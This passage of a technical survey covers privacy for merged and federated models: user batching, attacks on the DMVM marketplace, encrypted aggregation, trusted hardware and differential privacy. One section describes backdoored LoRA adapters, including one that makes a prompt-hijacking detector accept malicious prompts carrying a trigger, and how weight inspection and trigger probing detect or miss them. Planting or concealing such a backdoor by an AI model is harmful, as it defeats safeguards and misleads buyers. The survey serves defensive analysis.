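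Users' models change between rounds, but by less as training settles. In one experiment by So and colleagues, the server chose 8 of 40 users per round to train a small network to read handwritten digits. They used the merges from rounds 260 to 299 to estimate each user's model. The average squared error was 0.00172 of the model's squared size, so the estimates were off by roughly 4% of the size of the weights.

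That may not be accurate enough to recover what a user's own data contributed, because all the users start each round from the same global model and probably move only a short distance from it. Because So and colleagues don't report how close the global model already was to each user's, it isn't clear how much of the individual updates the server recovered. An attacker can avoid this difficulty when finished models are merged, since a contributor who trains once and submits the same weights to several merges gives the aggregator exact equations.

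As a remedy, So and colleagues propose dividing users into fixed batches of $T$, whose members always take part together or not at all. With eight users in batches of two, a server that needs four users per round has six groups to choose from instead of 70. The server can't separate the two members of a batch, however it combines the merges. So and colleagues prove that any scheme meeting their privacy definition must use batches like these.

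They tested the idea with 120 users, 12 of whom took part in each round. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In the uneven split, each user's private photographs all showed the same kind of object.

| Selection of users | Smallest number of models the server can isolate | Possible groups | Accuracy, even split | Accuracy, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
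| Random | 1 | about 10¹⁶ | 64.64% | 45.20% |
| Batches of 3 | 3 | about 91,000 | 64.80% | 47.21% |
| Batches of 4 | 4 | 4,060 | 64.95% | 47.00% |
| Batches of 6 | 6 | 190 | 65.01% | 46.35% |
| Batches of 12 | 12 | 10 | 55.70% | 37.74% |

Small batches barely reduce accuracy. Their advantage on the uneven data seems to come from giving users more equal turns, because a scheme that favoured rarely chosen users without using batches reached 47.89% accuracy. Large batches do badly because one absent member keeps the whole batch out. If each user is available 70% of the time, a batch of three is complete in 34% of rounds, but a batch of twelve is complete in only 1.4%, so the server has to skip many rounds.

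Batching hides each contributor's weights from a curious server, but colluding members can help the server uncover them. In a batch of two, a member who colludes with the server can subtract its own weights from the batch's total to get the other member's. A consortium should therefore make each batch at least two larger than the number of members it thinks might collude. If one hospital leaves, the rest of its batch has to leave too, or comparing the merges before and after will reveal that hospital's weights.

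### DMVM: a marketplace that merges every group

DMVM, the marketplace protocol that Alipour and Amiri proposed in July 2026, can't use batches because it has to value each seller separately. To calculate a seller's Shapley value, the buyer compares groups with and without that seller, and so receives the pairs of merges that subtraction requires. A version of DMVM that needs less computation samples only some of these comparisons, but each sample is still such a pair.

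To stop the buyer from subtracting, DMVM combines masks with the kind of weight transformation that other researchers use against unauthorised merging. The protocol runs as follows for every group of two or more sellers:

1. The sellers agree on a secret random order for the hidden units of each feed-forward block. They also agree on a secret number $\rho$ for each pair of query and key matrices. They choose new secrets for every group.
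2. Each seller reorders its hidden units, multiplies its query weights by $\rho$ and divides its key weights by $\rho$. It also divides all of these weights by the size of the group.
3. Each seller subtracts a random mask from the result. It sends the masked weights to the buyer and the mask to all the other sellers in the group.
4. Every seller adds up the group's masks and sends the total to the buyer, who checks that the copies agree.
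5. The buyer adds this total to the masked weights and gets the group's merged model.

Everyone in a group uses the same secrets, so their weights merge normally, but different groups use different secrets, which prevents a buyer from isolating one seller by subtraction. Suppose a block has two hidden units with one weight each. In their original order, the average weights are (1.005, 0.40) for sellers 1 and 2 and (1.02, 0.43) for all three sellers. Subtracting twice the first average from three times the second gives seller 3's weights, (1.05, 0.49). If the larger group's secret order swaps the units, the buyer sees (0.43, 1.02) for that group, and the same subtraction gives (−0.72, 2.26) instead of seller 3's weights.

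Alipour and Amiri conclude that buyers can't reconstruct individual models by subtracting merges, but they neither prove this nor test an attack. Their appendix proves limits on valuation errors, and its only test of harmful sellers uses mislabelled data. The appendix doesn't address either of the two attacks below, which are inferred from the published algorithm and untested.

### A seller who colludes with the buyer

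Write $W_i$ for seller $i$'s first feed-forward matrix, $P_S$ for the secret order of group $S$ and $m_i$ for the seller's mask. The buyer receives the masked matrix $e_i$, and all the other sellers in the group receive $m_i$. Adding the two gives

$$e_i + m_i = \frac{P_S W_i}{|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the size of the group. A colluding seller knows the secret order as well as the mask, so it and the buyer can recover $W_i$ exactly. The same works for the query and key matrices. One colluder in the group of all nine sellers would expose the other eight, without any comparison between groups. The buyer may not even need an accomplice if it can register as a seller under another name.

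Pairwise masks would prevent this leak. In the first example, if contributor 3 colluded with the aggregator, it could remove only the mask of 757 that it shares with contributor 1. That would change contributor 1's masked value from 272 to 515, which the mask of 412 would still hide.

Even with better masks, DMVM would remain open to collusion because it merges every pair of sellers. A colluding seller who gets its merge with seller 1 from the buyer can undo the secret order and subtract its own weights, leaving seller 1's. Leaving out the pairs wouldn't help much, because the colluder knows the secrets of every group it belongs to. It could undo them for its groups with sellers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, then subtract its own weights from each. This would give it the three pair totals from the earlier example, from which it could solve for each seller's weights.

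### A buyer who works alone

In DMVM, the buyer may supply the base model that all the sellers fine-tune. Each merged model is then the base model with its hidden units reordered and its weights slightly changed. In the example above, suppose the base weights of the two units are (1.00, 0.40). The buyer sees (0.43, 1.02) for the larger group and can tell by comparison with the base that the units are in reverse order. The buyer then swaps them back, repeats the subtraction and gets seller 3's true weights, (1.05, 0.49).

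A real block has thousands of hidden units, but each is easy to recognise by its long list of weights. The Anchor-Guided Attack already matches units this way for single protected models. Merges should be easier to match, because averaging several sellers' deltas usually leaves a smaller change from the base than one delta alone. The buyer might not even need the base, since two merges with mostly the same sellers are probably close enough to match with each other.

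The secret number $\rho$ is a weaker protection than the secret matrices used in MergeLock. The buyer can treat the merged query matrix $Q$ and the base's $Q_{pre}$ as two long lists of numbers and estimate

$$\hat\rho = \frac{Q\cdot Q_{pre}}{\lVert Q_{pre}\rVert^2}$$

The estimate is slightly off because the merged matrix also contains the sellers' changes. Even with this error, if very small terms are ignored, the buyer's subtraction recovers all of the seller's delta except the part that points in the same direction as the base matrix. A query matrix in the CLIP model that Alipour and Amiri used has 589,824 entries, so the buyer loses one direction out of 589,824.

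The algorithm also gives transformations only for these two kinds of layers. If the sellers also fine-tune the token embeddings, the buyer could subtract those directly unless the sellers protect them in some other way. A researcher could easily test the whole attack by isolating each seller's model from the merges and measuring how well it does on that seller's own task.

A buyer who only wants the skill doesn't need to isolate any one seller's model, because it already has a working merge of all the sellers' models and could keep it without paying. If the buyer received only the score of each merge, it would have no weights to keep or subtract, but somebody else would have to run the merges on the buyer's test data.

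### Hidden contributions may contain backdoors

An aggregator can't check contributions that it can't see. Bonawitz and colleagues say their protocol doesn't verify what members submit. The server can detect an obviously broken result and repeat the round with other members, but a member who had doubled their weights would be hard to detect. Members could prove that their numbers lie in an allowed range without revealing them, although in 2017 one such proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol. A backdoor could still pass that test, because its weights can all be of normal size. DMVM checks that the sellers agree on the total mask, but that check gives no information about the contributions under the mask.

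Good performance also doesn't show that a contribution is safe. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained an adapter to recognise prompts that try to hijack a language model. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made it accept every malicious prompt that began with a particular citation of an internet standard. On ordinary prompts it was right 95.7% of the time, as often as an adapter trained without poisoned examples. A marketplace that pays by performance would probably pay the seller of the poisoned adapter in full. Averaging with other models might weaken a backdoor, but a seller could enlarge its delta beforehand to compensate, and secure aggregation would hide that it had done so.

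Inspecting the weights helps in some cases. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, from November 2026, the main backdoor made generated code send its web requests to a different address. A language model that read summaries of the weights found most of these backdoors in models with fully fine-tuned layers, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It was less reliable when fewer of the training examples were poisoned, and it missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. The tests all used a model with 270 million parameters, and nobody tried to evade detection.

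The same reader missed every backdoored LoRA adapter, even the seven whose summaries showed the telltale word. Lelle found that some backdoored adapters do leave visible traces in their weights. Unlike the adapters that the reader missed, his also changed the feed-forward layers, where the signs of the backdoor were strongest. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a measure of how unevenly an adapter's changes were spread over the model's matrices separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the clean ones, but there were only four clean ones. The measure worked much less well on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, where a poisoned adapter ranked above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

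Running the model was more reliable in both studies. When given a comparison of outputs instead, the reader detected most of the adapters it had missed. Lelle put various phrases in front of malicious prompts and checked whether any phrase made the adapter accept the prompts. This test separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some phrases resembled the trigger, and the thresholds also worked on two other base models. When no phrase resembled the trigger, the test still detected 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm. But one of its two measures failed completely for a trigger made of common words.

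An aggregator with only the sum can run tests like these on the merged model, but a positive result doesn't show who planted the backdoor. To find out, it could make new merges that each leave out one member and see when the backdoor disappears, but it could also use those merges to calculate every member's weights. With batches, it could trace the backdoor only to a batch. The members could instead let an inspector examine each contribution before they apply the masks, but they would have to trust the inspector with all their weights.

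## Encrypted computation and isolated hardware

Secure aggregation hides the members' weights while the aggregator adds them up. To do more with a contribution, such as run it for a customer, the aggregator needs a way to compute with weights it can't read. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, and only the agreed key holders can decrypt the result. A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the weights, but the hardware stops the machine's operator from accessing the memory that holds them.

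### Adding encrypted weights

Take the three contributors from the previous section, whose weights as whole numbers were 103, 98 and 105. Suppose the secret key is $s = 37$ and all arithmetic is modulo 100,000. To encrypt a weight $m$, a contributor picks a random number $c_1$ and a small error $e$, computes

$$c_0 = 100m + e - s\,c_1$$

and sends the pair $(c_0, c_1)$ to the aggregator.

| Contributor | Weight | Error | $c_1$ | $c_0$ |
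|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 4,210 | 54,533 |
| 2 | 98 | −2 | 8,125 | 9,173 |
| 3 | 105 | 1 | 2,940 | 1,721 |
| Sum | 306 | 2 | 15,275 | 65,427 |

The aggregator sees only the last two columns and adds up each. A key holder then computes 65,427 + 37 × 15,275, which is 30,602 modulo 100,000. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 306, the correct total. The errors are too small to affect the rounding, but without them anyone who knew one weight could solve for the key. This example has so few possible keys that anyone could try them all, so real schemes use polynomials with thousands of coefficients.

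Security depends on who holds the decryption key. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) points out that designs in which all contributors have the same key fail if a single contributor colludes with the aggregator. Multiparty encryption instead splits the key into shares, for example 12, 9 and 16. To decrypt the total, each contributor multiplies its share by 15,275, adds some noise and reveals the result. Without the noise, anyone could divide by 15,275 to get the share. Hosseini and colleagues extend this so that any $k$ contributors can decrypt but fewer can't. The noise usually has to be very large, which can easily double the amount of data the contributors send. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid the need for such large noise by cancelling the encryption errors during decryption,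 but their scheme can only compute averages.

With masks, the aggregator always learns the sum. If the members use a split key instead, they can exchange their decryption results among themselves so that the aggregator learns nothing. Neither method stops members from subtracting once they have the merge.

The delay from encryption is acceptable when the updates only need to be summed. In a test by Hosseini and colleagues with eight clients and a network of 600,000 weights, encryption increased the time per training round from 2.1 to 12.3 seconds. Compressing the updates 75-fold reduced the time to 2.9 seconds, but accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 96.3% for ordinary training. For LoRA updates to a language model, *FedShield-LLM* (2025) reports about 15 seconds to encrypt each client's update and less than a second to decrypt the total. Contributors who merge finished models only once would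 hardly notice such a delay.

### Why running a language model costs so much more

Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder than adding them. The product of $c_0 + c_1s$ and $c_0' + c_1's$ contains a term in $s^2$, so the result has three parts instead of two. As *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains, the server then needs extra steps to bring the result back to two parts and to its original scale. Each multiplication also reduces how many more the server can do. When it can do no more, it has to restore that capacity through bootstrapping, which takes about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

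A language model needs long chains of multiplications. Some of its steps, such as the softmax in attention, aren't sums or products, so the server has to approximate them with polynomials. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system that runs Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts. They note that a wider range of inputs requires a polynomial of higher degree. A few activations in a large language model are far larger than the rest, so the polynomial used for all of them has to cover a wider range.

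Encrypted computation is getting faster quickly. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 366.4 seconds on one H100, a data-centre GPU. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

These times cover only the prompt. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) also generated text under encryption, without the client decrypting each token and sending it back. Each new token from GPT-2 small took 544 seconds on one H100, nearly three-quarters of which went to 1,072 bootstraps at 0.37 seconds each. For Llama-3-8B, they project 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token, so a 200-token answer would take more than three days. Better software could probably make this much faster, since You and colleagues bootstrap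 in 0.019 seconds on the same type of GPU, though with different settings.

All three systems encrypt the client's prompt but leave the model's weights readable by the server, so they don't protect a contributor. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that the server can hold encrypted weights instead. Encrypting only an adapter might add little to the running time, because the adapter's matrices are small and the nonlinear steps already take most of the time. The service would still take minutes per token.

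### A merged classifier that nobody decrypts

*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) encrypts only the last step of a classifier. Each client fine-tunes an adapter and a head on the same public base model. The head is a single matrix that turns the model's features (the numbers it computes for an input) into a score for each class. The client keeps the adapter and sends the server the encrypted change to its head. The server averages these changes, giving more weight to clients with more examples of a class, and never decrypts the result.

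To classify a text, a client computes the features on its own machine, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server applies the encrypted head and finds the class with the highest score without decrypting anything. The other clients then help convert the answer so that only the client who asked can read it. Nobody sees the merged head, so nobody can subtract their own contribution from it. The server also keeps the total number of examples in each class encrypted, because otherwise all the clients but one could subtract their own counts from the total to get the last client's.

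On five tasks, the method was 61% to 79% accurate, compared with 20% to 48% for a client training alone. It kept 85% to 96% of the accuracy of a merged model that everyone could read. One classification took 443 to 1,713 seconds on a single processor core, or 56 to 255 seconds with a GPU doing the bootstrapping.

The client receives only the name of the class, because the scores would let it reconstruct the head. If the client sends features of all zeros, the scores are the head's constant terms. If it then sets the first feature to one, the change in the scores is the first column of the head's weight matrix. With $d$ features, $d+1$ answers reveal the whole head. Returning only class names slows copying but doesn't prevent it. Kanpak and colleagues needed three to five queries per weight to make a copy that agreed with the original 90% of the time. A four-class head with 768 features has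 about 3,000 weights, so at 56 seconds per query the copy would take at least six days.

The contributors' records seem fairly safe even if someone gets the head. When the researchers gave an attacker the unencrypted head, membership inference did no better than guessing, with an AUC between 49% and 53%. The encryption therefore appears to matter more for protecting the skill than for protecting the records.

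Two weaknesses remain in the encryption itself. A dishonest server could ask the clients to decrypt part of the head instead of an answer, and they couldn't tell the difference. The tested version also adds much less noise during decryption than its security proof requires, and adding enough would make the answer unreadable. A client who repeats the same query many times could average out the noise and might then recover the secret key.

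### The Intel TDX service for a private adapter

A TEE avoids the extra computation that encrypted arithmetic requires because the processor works on unencrypted numbers. The rest of the machine, including the operating system and the software that manages its virtual machines, cannot access the isolated program's memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes several types of TEE. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, and some NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to the GPU's memory.

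Isolation is of little use to a contributor who doesn't know what program is running inside. The hardware therefore measures the program as it starts, by computing a short digest that changes if any of the code changes. It signs the digest with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The contributor checks this signed statement, a process called remote attestation, and sends its secrets only after the check succeeds.

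*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, from November 2026, applies this to an adapter owner and a client who trust neither the cloud operator nor each other with their data. They agree beforehand on the public base model, the settings and the program that will run. The operator stores the adapter in encrypted form. The service then works as follows:

1. The client and the owner each open their own encrypted connection to the service and send it a fresh random number.
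2. The service returns a signed statement that covers the random number, the public key of the connection and a log of everything the machine loaded at start-up. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement, and the public key prevents it from redirecting the connection to another machine.
3. Each party checks the signature, the processor's security updates and the start-up log. Neither relies on the other's check.
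4. The owner sends the decryption key. The service decrypts the adapter in isolated memory, checks it and attaches it to the base model without writing the decrypted weights to disk. It passes on the exact bytes it has checked, so the operator can't swap the file between the check and its use.
5. The client sends a prompt over its own connection and receives the answer there. The owner never sees the prompt, and the client never sees the adapter.

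In one test, an automatic update changed three entries in the start-up log, so the checker rejected the machine and the owner's key stayed secret. This is the intended behaviour, but it means the parties must approve every legitimate update before the service can resume.

The protected service produced the same tokens as an unprotected version on all 400 dialogue turns with each of three models, and took 0.23 to 0.27 seconds longer per request. The unprotected version also ran inside the isolated machine, so this difference includes the connection and the extra software but not any slowdown from the isolation itself.

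Speed is a bigger problem. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated 1.98 tokens per second on the isolated CPU, compared with 72.45 on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode. The CPU version might be fast enough to draft meeting minutes overnight, but not for conversation. The researchers didn't run the two-party protocol on the GPU, so its figure is only a speed comparison. A complete GPU service would have to prove the state of both the CPU and the GPU before either party released its secrets.

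A consortium could use the same kind of machine to merge models. It could then use methods that need each adapter separately, and could test every contribution for backdoors without letting a human inspector see the weights. Merging models this way wouldn't prevent subtraction either.

### PKUS and the split between enclave and GPU

*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) presents PKUS, a system that isolates only the adapters. Each contributor's adapter runs in its own enclave on an AMD processor, while the base model runs on an ordinary GPU. When the GPU reaches a matrix with an adapter, it sends the current activations $x$ to the enclave, which returns the adapter's output, $\Delta W x$. The GPU adds this to its own result.

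If several contributors have adapters for that matrix, PKUS averages their outputs, which has the same effect as averaging their deltas but doesn't require anyone to build the merged weights. A contributor can withdraw by shutting down its enclave. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers divided each dataset among four contributors. On judging film reviews, the combined adapters scored 95.7%, against 95.8% for a single adapter trained on all the data, but on questions about a text they scored 76.1% against 88.2%.

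The table gives the average time per request over three tasks.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU, no protection | 7.1 s | 5.2 s |
| PKUS | 12.0 s | 8.3 s |
| Whole model in an isolated CPU | 69.1 s | 86.2 s |
| Homomorphic encryption (THOR) | 5,156 s | 5,944 s |

Some of PKUS's speed comes from pruning, which removed 61% to 80% of the adapters' weights and roughly halved the time per request. The last row of the table is already out of date, because You et al. ran THOR's method for BERT, an older language model, 24.5 times faster than originally reported. The same speedup here would still leave homomorphic encryption at about four minutes per request.

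However, PKUS probably doesn't hide the adapter from the operator. The operator controls the GPU, so it sees both $x$ and $\Delta W x$. If it sends (1, 0, 0, …), the enclave returns the first column of $\Delta W$. Recovering a matrix with 2,048 columns would take 2,048 such answers. Ordinary text would also work, because every token gives the operator another equation for $\Delta W$, and a few pages could be enough. The same attack led Kanpak and colleagues to return only class names. Cai and colleagues say the adapter's parameters stay hidden, but their security analysis doesn't consider this attack. The operator can also read the clients' prompts, since the base model runs on its GPU.

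### Adversaries and remaining exposure

The table applies the adversaries from the first section to the four designs.

| Adversary | Encrypted sum that members decrypt | HE-OFT | Intel TDX service | PKUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader | Not stopped if the members publish the merge | Stopped, since nobody releases the merged head | Stopped, since the stored adapter is encrypted | Stopped, since nobody releases the adapter |
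| Aggregator | Stopped, unless enough key holders collude | Stopped if it follows the protocol | Doesn't apply to a single adapter | Probably not stopped |
| Fellow contributor | Not stopped from subtracting | Stopped from subtracting | Doesn't apply to a single adapter | Stopped, since each adapter has its own enclave |
| Cloud operator | Stopped while it adds the weights | Stopped if it follows the protocol | Stopped, apart from side channels | Probably not stopped |
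| User with query access | Not stopped if the members offer the merge as a service | Slowed down | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing or its use of shared memory. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* lists attacks on TDX that count instructions, run a program one step at a time or observe the processor's cache. Attestation doesn't prevent these attacks, because it establishes only which program is running. The client's prompt may be more exposed than the adapter, because a model looks up different table entries for different words but usually carries out the same matrix operations whatever the weights are. The size and number of messages can also reveal the length of an answer.

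Both parties also have to trust the hardware maker. Anyone who obtained a valid signing key, or found a flaw in the processor, could make an unsafe machine pass the checks. Requiring current security updates protects only against flaws that Intel has already fixed. Homomorphic encryption doesn't require this trust, so it may suit contributors who need only a sum and can handle the extra computation.

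Customers see the model's answers under both approaches. A customer of the TDX service can train a copy on them, as with StolenLoRA, or try to extract training text. An isolated service can read the queries, so its owner could have it look for suspicious patterns. PKUS also lets owners set an expiry date and a maximum number of requests for each client. A server that receives only encrypted queries can count but not read them. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* therefore leaves model copying and membership inference to a separate mechanism, such as differential privacy.

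## Differential privacy for contributed weights

Encryption and isolated hardware restrict who can see the weights, so they don't help a contributor who publishes a model or joins a merge that every member receives. Differential privacy can protect these contributors because it limits how much the weights can depend on any single record, no matter who examines them. It adds randomness to training, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

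### The definition

Suppose a hospital could train its model with a particular patient's report and without it, drawing fresh random numbers each time. The two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, differ only in that report. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

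The set $S$ could be all the models that complete a certain sentence with the patient's name. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including her report makes training at most about 1.1 times as likely to produce such a model, plus the small allowance $\delta$. The same limit applies with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so leaving the report out can't make any result much more likely either.

This $\delta$ is a probability and is unrelated to the weight delta $\tau$. Researchers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records. They sometimes compare datasets that differ by one replaced record, instead of one added or removed record. A replacement is a removal plus an addition and can double $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ values from different papers aren't always comparable.

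### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Each round has four steps:

1. The contributor picks each record independently with a small probability.
2. It computes the gradient of each chosen record and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to that length.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divides by the expected number of records.
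4. It updates the weights with the result.

For example, a model might have two weights, with $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. An unusual report has the gradient (3, 4), with length 5, and an ordinary one has (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5. Clipping changes the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged, so the sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.4, 0.7), the noisy sum is (0.5, 1.1), and training uses half of that, (0.25, 0.55). Clipping ensures that no report can change the sum by more than a length of 1. Otherwise, removing the unusual report would change the sum by a length of 5, and the noise would be far too small to hide that.

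The contributor then calculates the total privacy loss from the sampling probability, $\sigma$ and the number of rounds. The clipping length does not affect the result because the noise grows in proportion to it. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a LoRA adapter on 6,988 maths problems, using about 128 problems in each of 50 rounds. A $\sigma$ of 0.484 gave $\varepsilon = 8$ with $\delta$ of about 0.000014. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1 required only about twice as much noise.

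### The best odds for a membership guesser

For any test of whether a record was in the training data, the definition limits the share of members it flags (TPR) in terms of the share of non-members it flags (FPR):

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

If we ignore $\delta$, the attacker's odds can therefore rise by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that factor is 2.72, so an attacker who starts at even odds can reach at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%.

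| $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% | 69.1% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 96.8% |

In their review, Jebreel and colleagues required an attack to flag members at 171 times the rate of non-members. Any $\varepsilon$ below about 5.1 rules out such an attack. But $\varepsilon = 8$, a common choice for language models, allows an attacker to become nearly certain that a record was in the data, even if it initially had only a 1% chance of being there. This also explains how Feng and Tramèr's tampered base models could defeat a loose guarantee.

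These are upper limits for the worst possible record and attack, and real attacks usually do less well. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on fine-tuned versions of Pythia, a language model with 1 billion parameters. One attack compares the fine-tuned model with the public base model. A stronger attack compares it with a second model, which the attacker fine-tunes in the same way on other data from the same source. The scores are AUC values, averaged over datasets and four ways of fine-tuning.

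| Attack | Fine-tuning data | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the base | Unlike the pretraining data | 88% | 51% | 51% |
| Compared with the base | Like the pretraining data | 97% | 55% | 51% |
| Compared with a second fine-tuned model | Unlike the pretraining data | 98% | 73% | 61% |
| Compared with a second fine-tuned model | Like the pretraining data | 100% | 78% | 64% |

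At $\varepsilon = 8$, an attacker who had only the base model did little better than guessing, but one who could obtain similar data still learned a good deal. The AUCs of 61% and 64% in the last column can't come from the target's leakage alone if the training was correct, because differential privacy limits AUC to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 52.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Marek and colleagues report the best result over several attack settings, which may have raised all the scores somewhat.

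### Why merging and subtraction don't weaken the guarantee

Anything computed from a differentially private model without going back to the data has the same guarantee as the model. Any given set of weights is almost equally likely with or without a patient's report, so any result calculated from the weights is too. The guarantee therefore still holds if an aggregator merges the weights, a buyer subtracts one merge from another, or an attacker subtracts the base and searches the delta for names. Suppose contributor 3 trained with $\varepsilon = 1$ and the aggregator isolates contributor 3's delta by comparing two merges, as described in the section on secure aggregation. The patients whose reports it trained on are still protected at $\varepsilon = 1$.

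The condition about not going back to the data is easy to break. The input statistics that hospitals send in *LoRAccord* need their own noise if they come from private records. Choosing the merging scale $\lambda$ also needs noise if members test it on private records. The usual trial runs to find a good learning rate use the data too, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their $\varepsilon$ covers only the final run.

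Differential privacy also makes deletion safer. If a hospital deletes a report and retrains from the base, the second training run never uses that report, so comparing the two versions reveals no more about the patient than the first version's $\varepsilon$ allows. Patients who remain in the data lose some privacy in both runs. With approximate unlearning by gradient ascent, the hospital uses the deleted report again to change the weights, so the first version's guarantee no longer covers the comparison.

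### Separate and overlapping records

If each person has only one record, held by one contributor, merging doesn't increase anyone's privacy loss. A patient of a hospital that trained with $\varepsilon = 1$ keeps that guarantee even if another member used $\varepsilon = 8$, because the other member's weights don't depend on her record. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, recommend that institutions such as hospitals and banks each set their own privacy target and add noise before sending anything, so they don't have to trust the aggregator.

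If three member hospitals each train on one report about the same patient with $\varepsilon = 1$, her privacy losses add up to 3. An attacker whose confidence started at 10% could then reach 69%, compared with 23% from one hospital's model. More careful accounting often gives a total somewhat below the sum, but a hospital can't do that accounting if it doesn't know where else its patients have been treated. Huang and colleagues attacked several models trained on one dataset. Differential privacy made their attack less successful, but combining the models still worked better than attacking any one of them.

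Several records about one person in the same dataset are a bigger problem. With $k$ records the guarantee for that person weakens to $k\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ grows much faster:

$$\delta_k = \delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

With the $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 0.000014$ of the maths example, $\delta$ rises to about 0.04 for two records and above 1 for three, where the formula guarantees nothing. Tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD, but a hospital whose patients have many reports each should make the patient the protected unit from the start.

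*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of protecting all of a person's records together. One keeps at most $k$ records per person and adds enough noise to cover all of them. The other averages each person's gradients and clips the average once, so that a person with 50 records has no more influence than a person with one. The paper used both to fine-tune the smallest GPT-2 on Enron emails, where the median sender had 2 emails and one had 5,049. With up to ten emails per sender, the first method gave a perplexity of 28.5 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 35.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 19.5 without privacy (lower is better). The second did slightly better at $\varepsilon = 1$ and slightly worse at $\varepsilon = 8$. The model is old and small, but the gap shows how much protecting all of a person's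 emails together can worsen its predictions.

### Merging private models trained on the same data

Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026), in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, consider an owner who has trained several models on one dataset at different privacy levels. Suppose one model has $\varepsilon = 1$, a more accurate one has $\varepsilon = 8$, and a new rule requires $\varepsilon = 4$. The owner can try either of two methods to meet the new target without training again.

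Random selection releases one of the models, chosen by a weighted coin toss, and keeps the others secret. To calculate the resulting guarantee, Yin and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that gives each model a loss $\varepsilon_\alpha$ for every number $\alpha$ above 1. If the owner picks model $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the combined loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i \pi_i\,e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_{\alpha,i}}$$

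The exponential gives the less private model more weight than its probability alone would. With privacy losses of 1 and 4 at $\alpha = 2$, and a 10% chance of releasing the less private model, the bound is 2.07, while the plain average is 1.3. The guarantee also depends on the coin toss, because the owner publishes the less private model unchanged if the toss selects it.

Linear combination releases a weighted average of the models. If the owner knows only each model's privacy loss, the average can be as revealing as publishing all the models. For example, one training method might store information about its data in the first weight, and another might use the second. The average halves both values, but anyone can recover them by doubling. Yin and colleagues prove a better bound for models from independent DP-SGD runs that use the whole dataset in every round, because the owner then knows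 how the noise combines. In tests on handwritten digits, linear combination generally gave higher accuracy than random selection at the same level of privacy.

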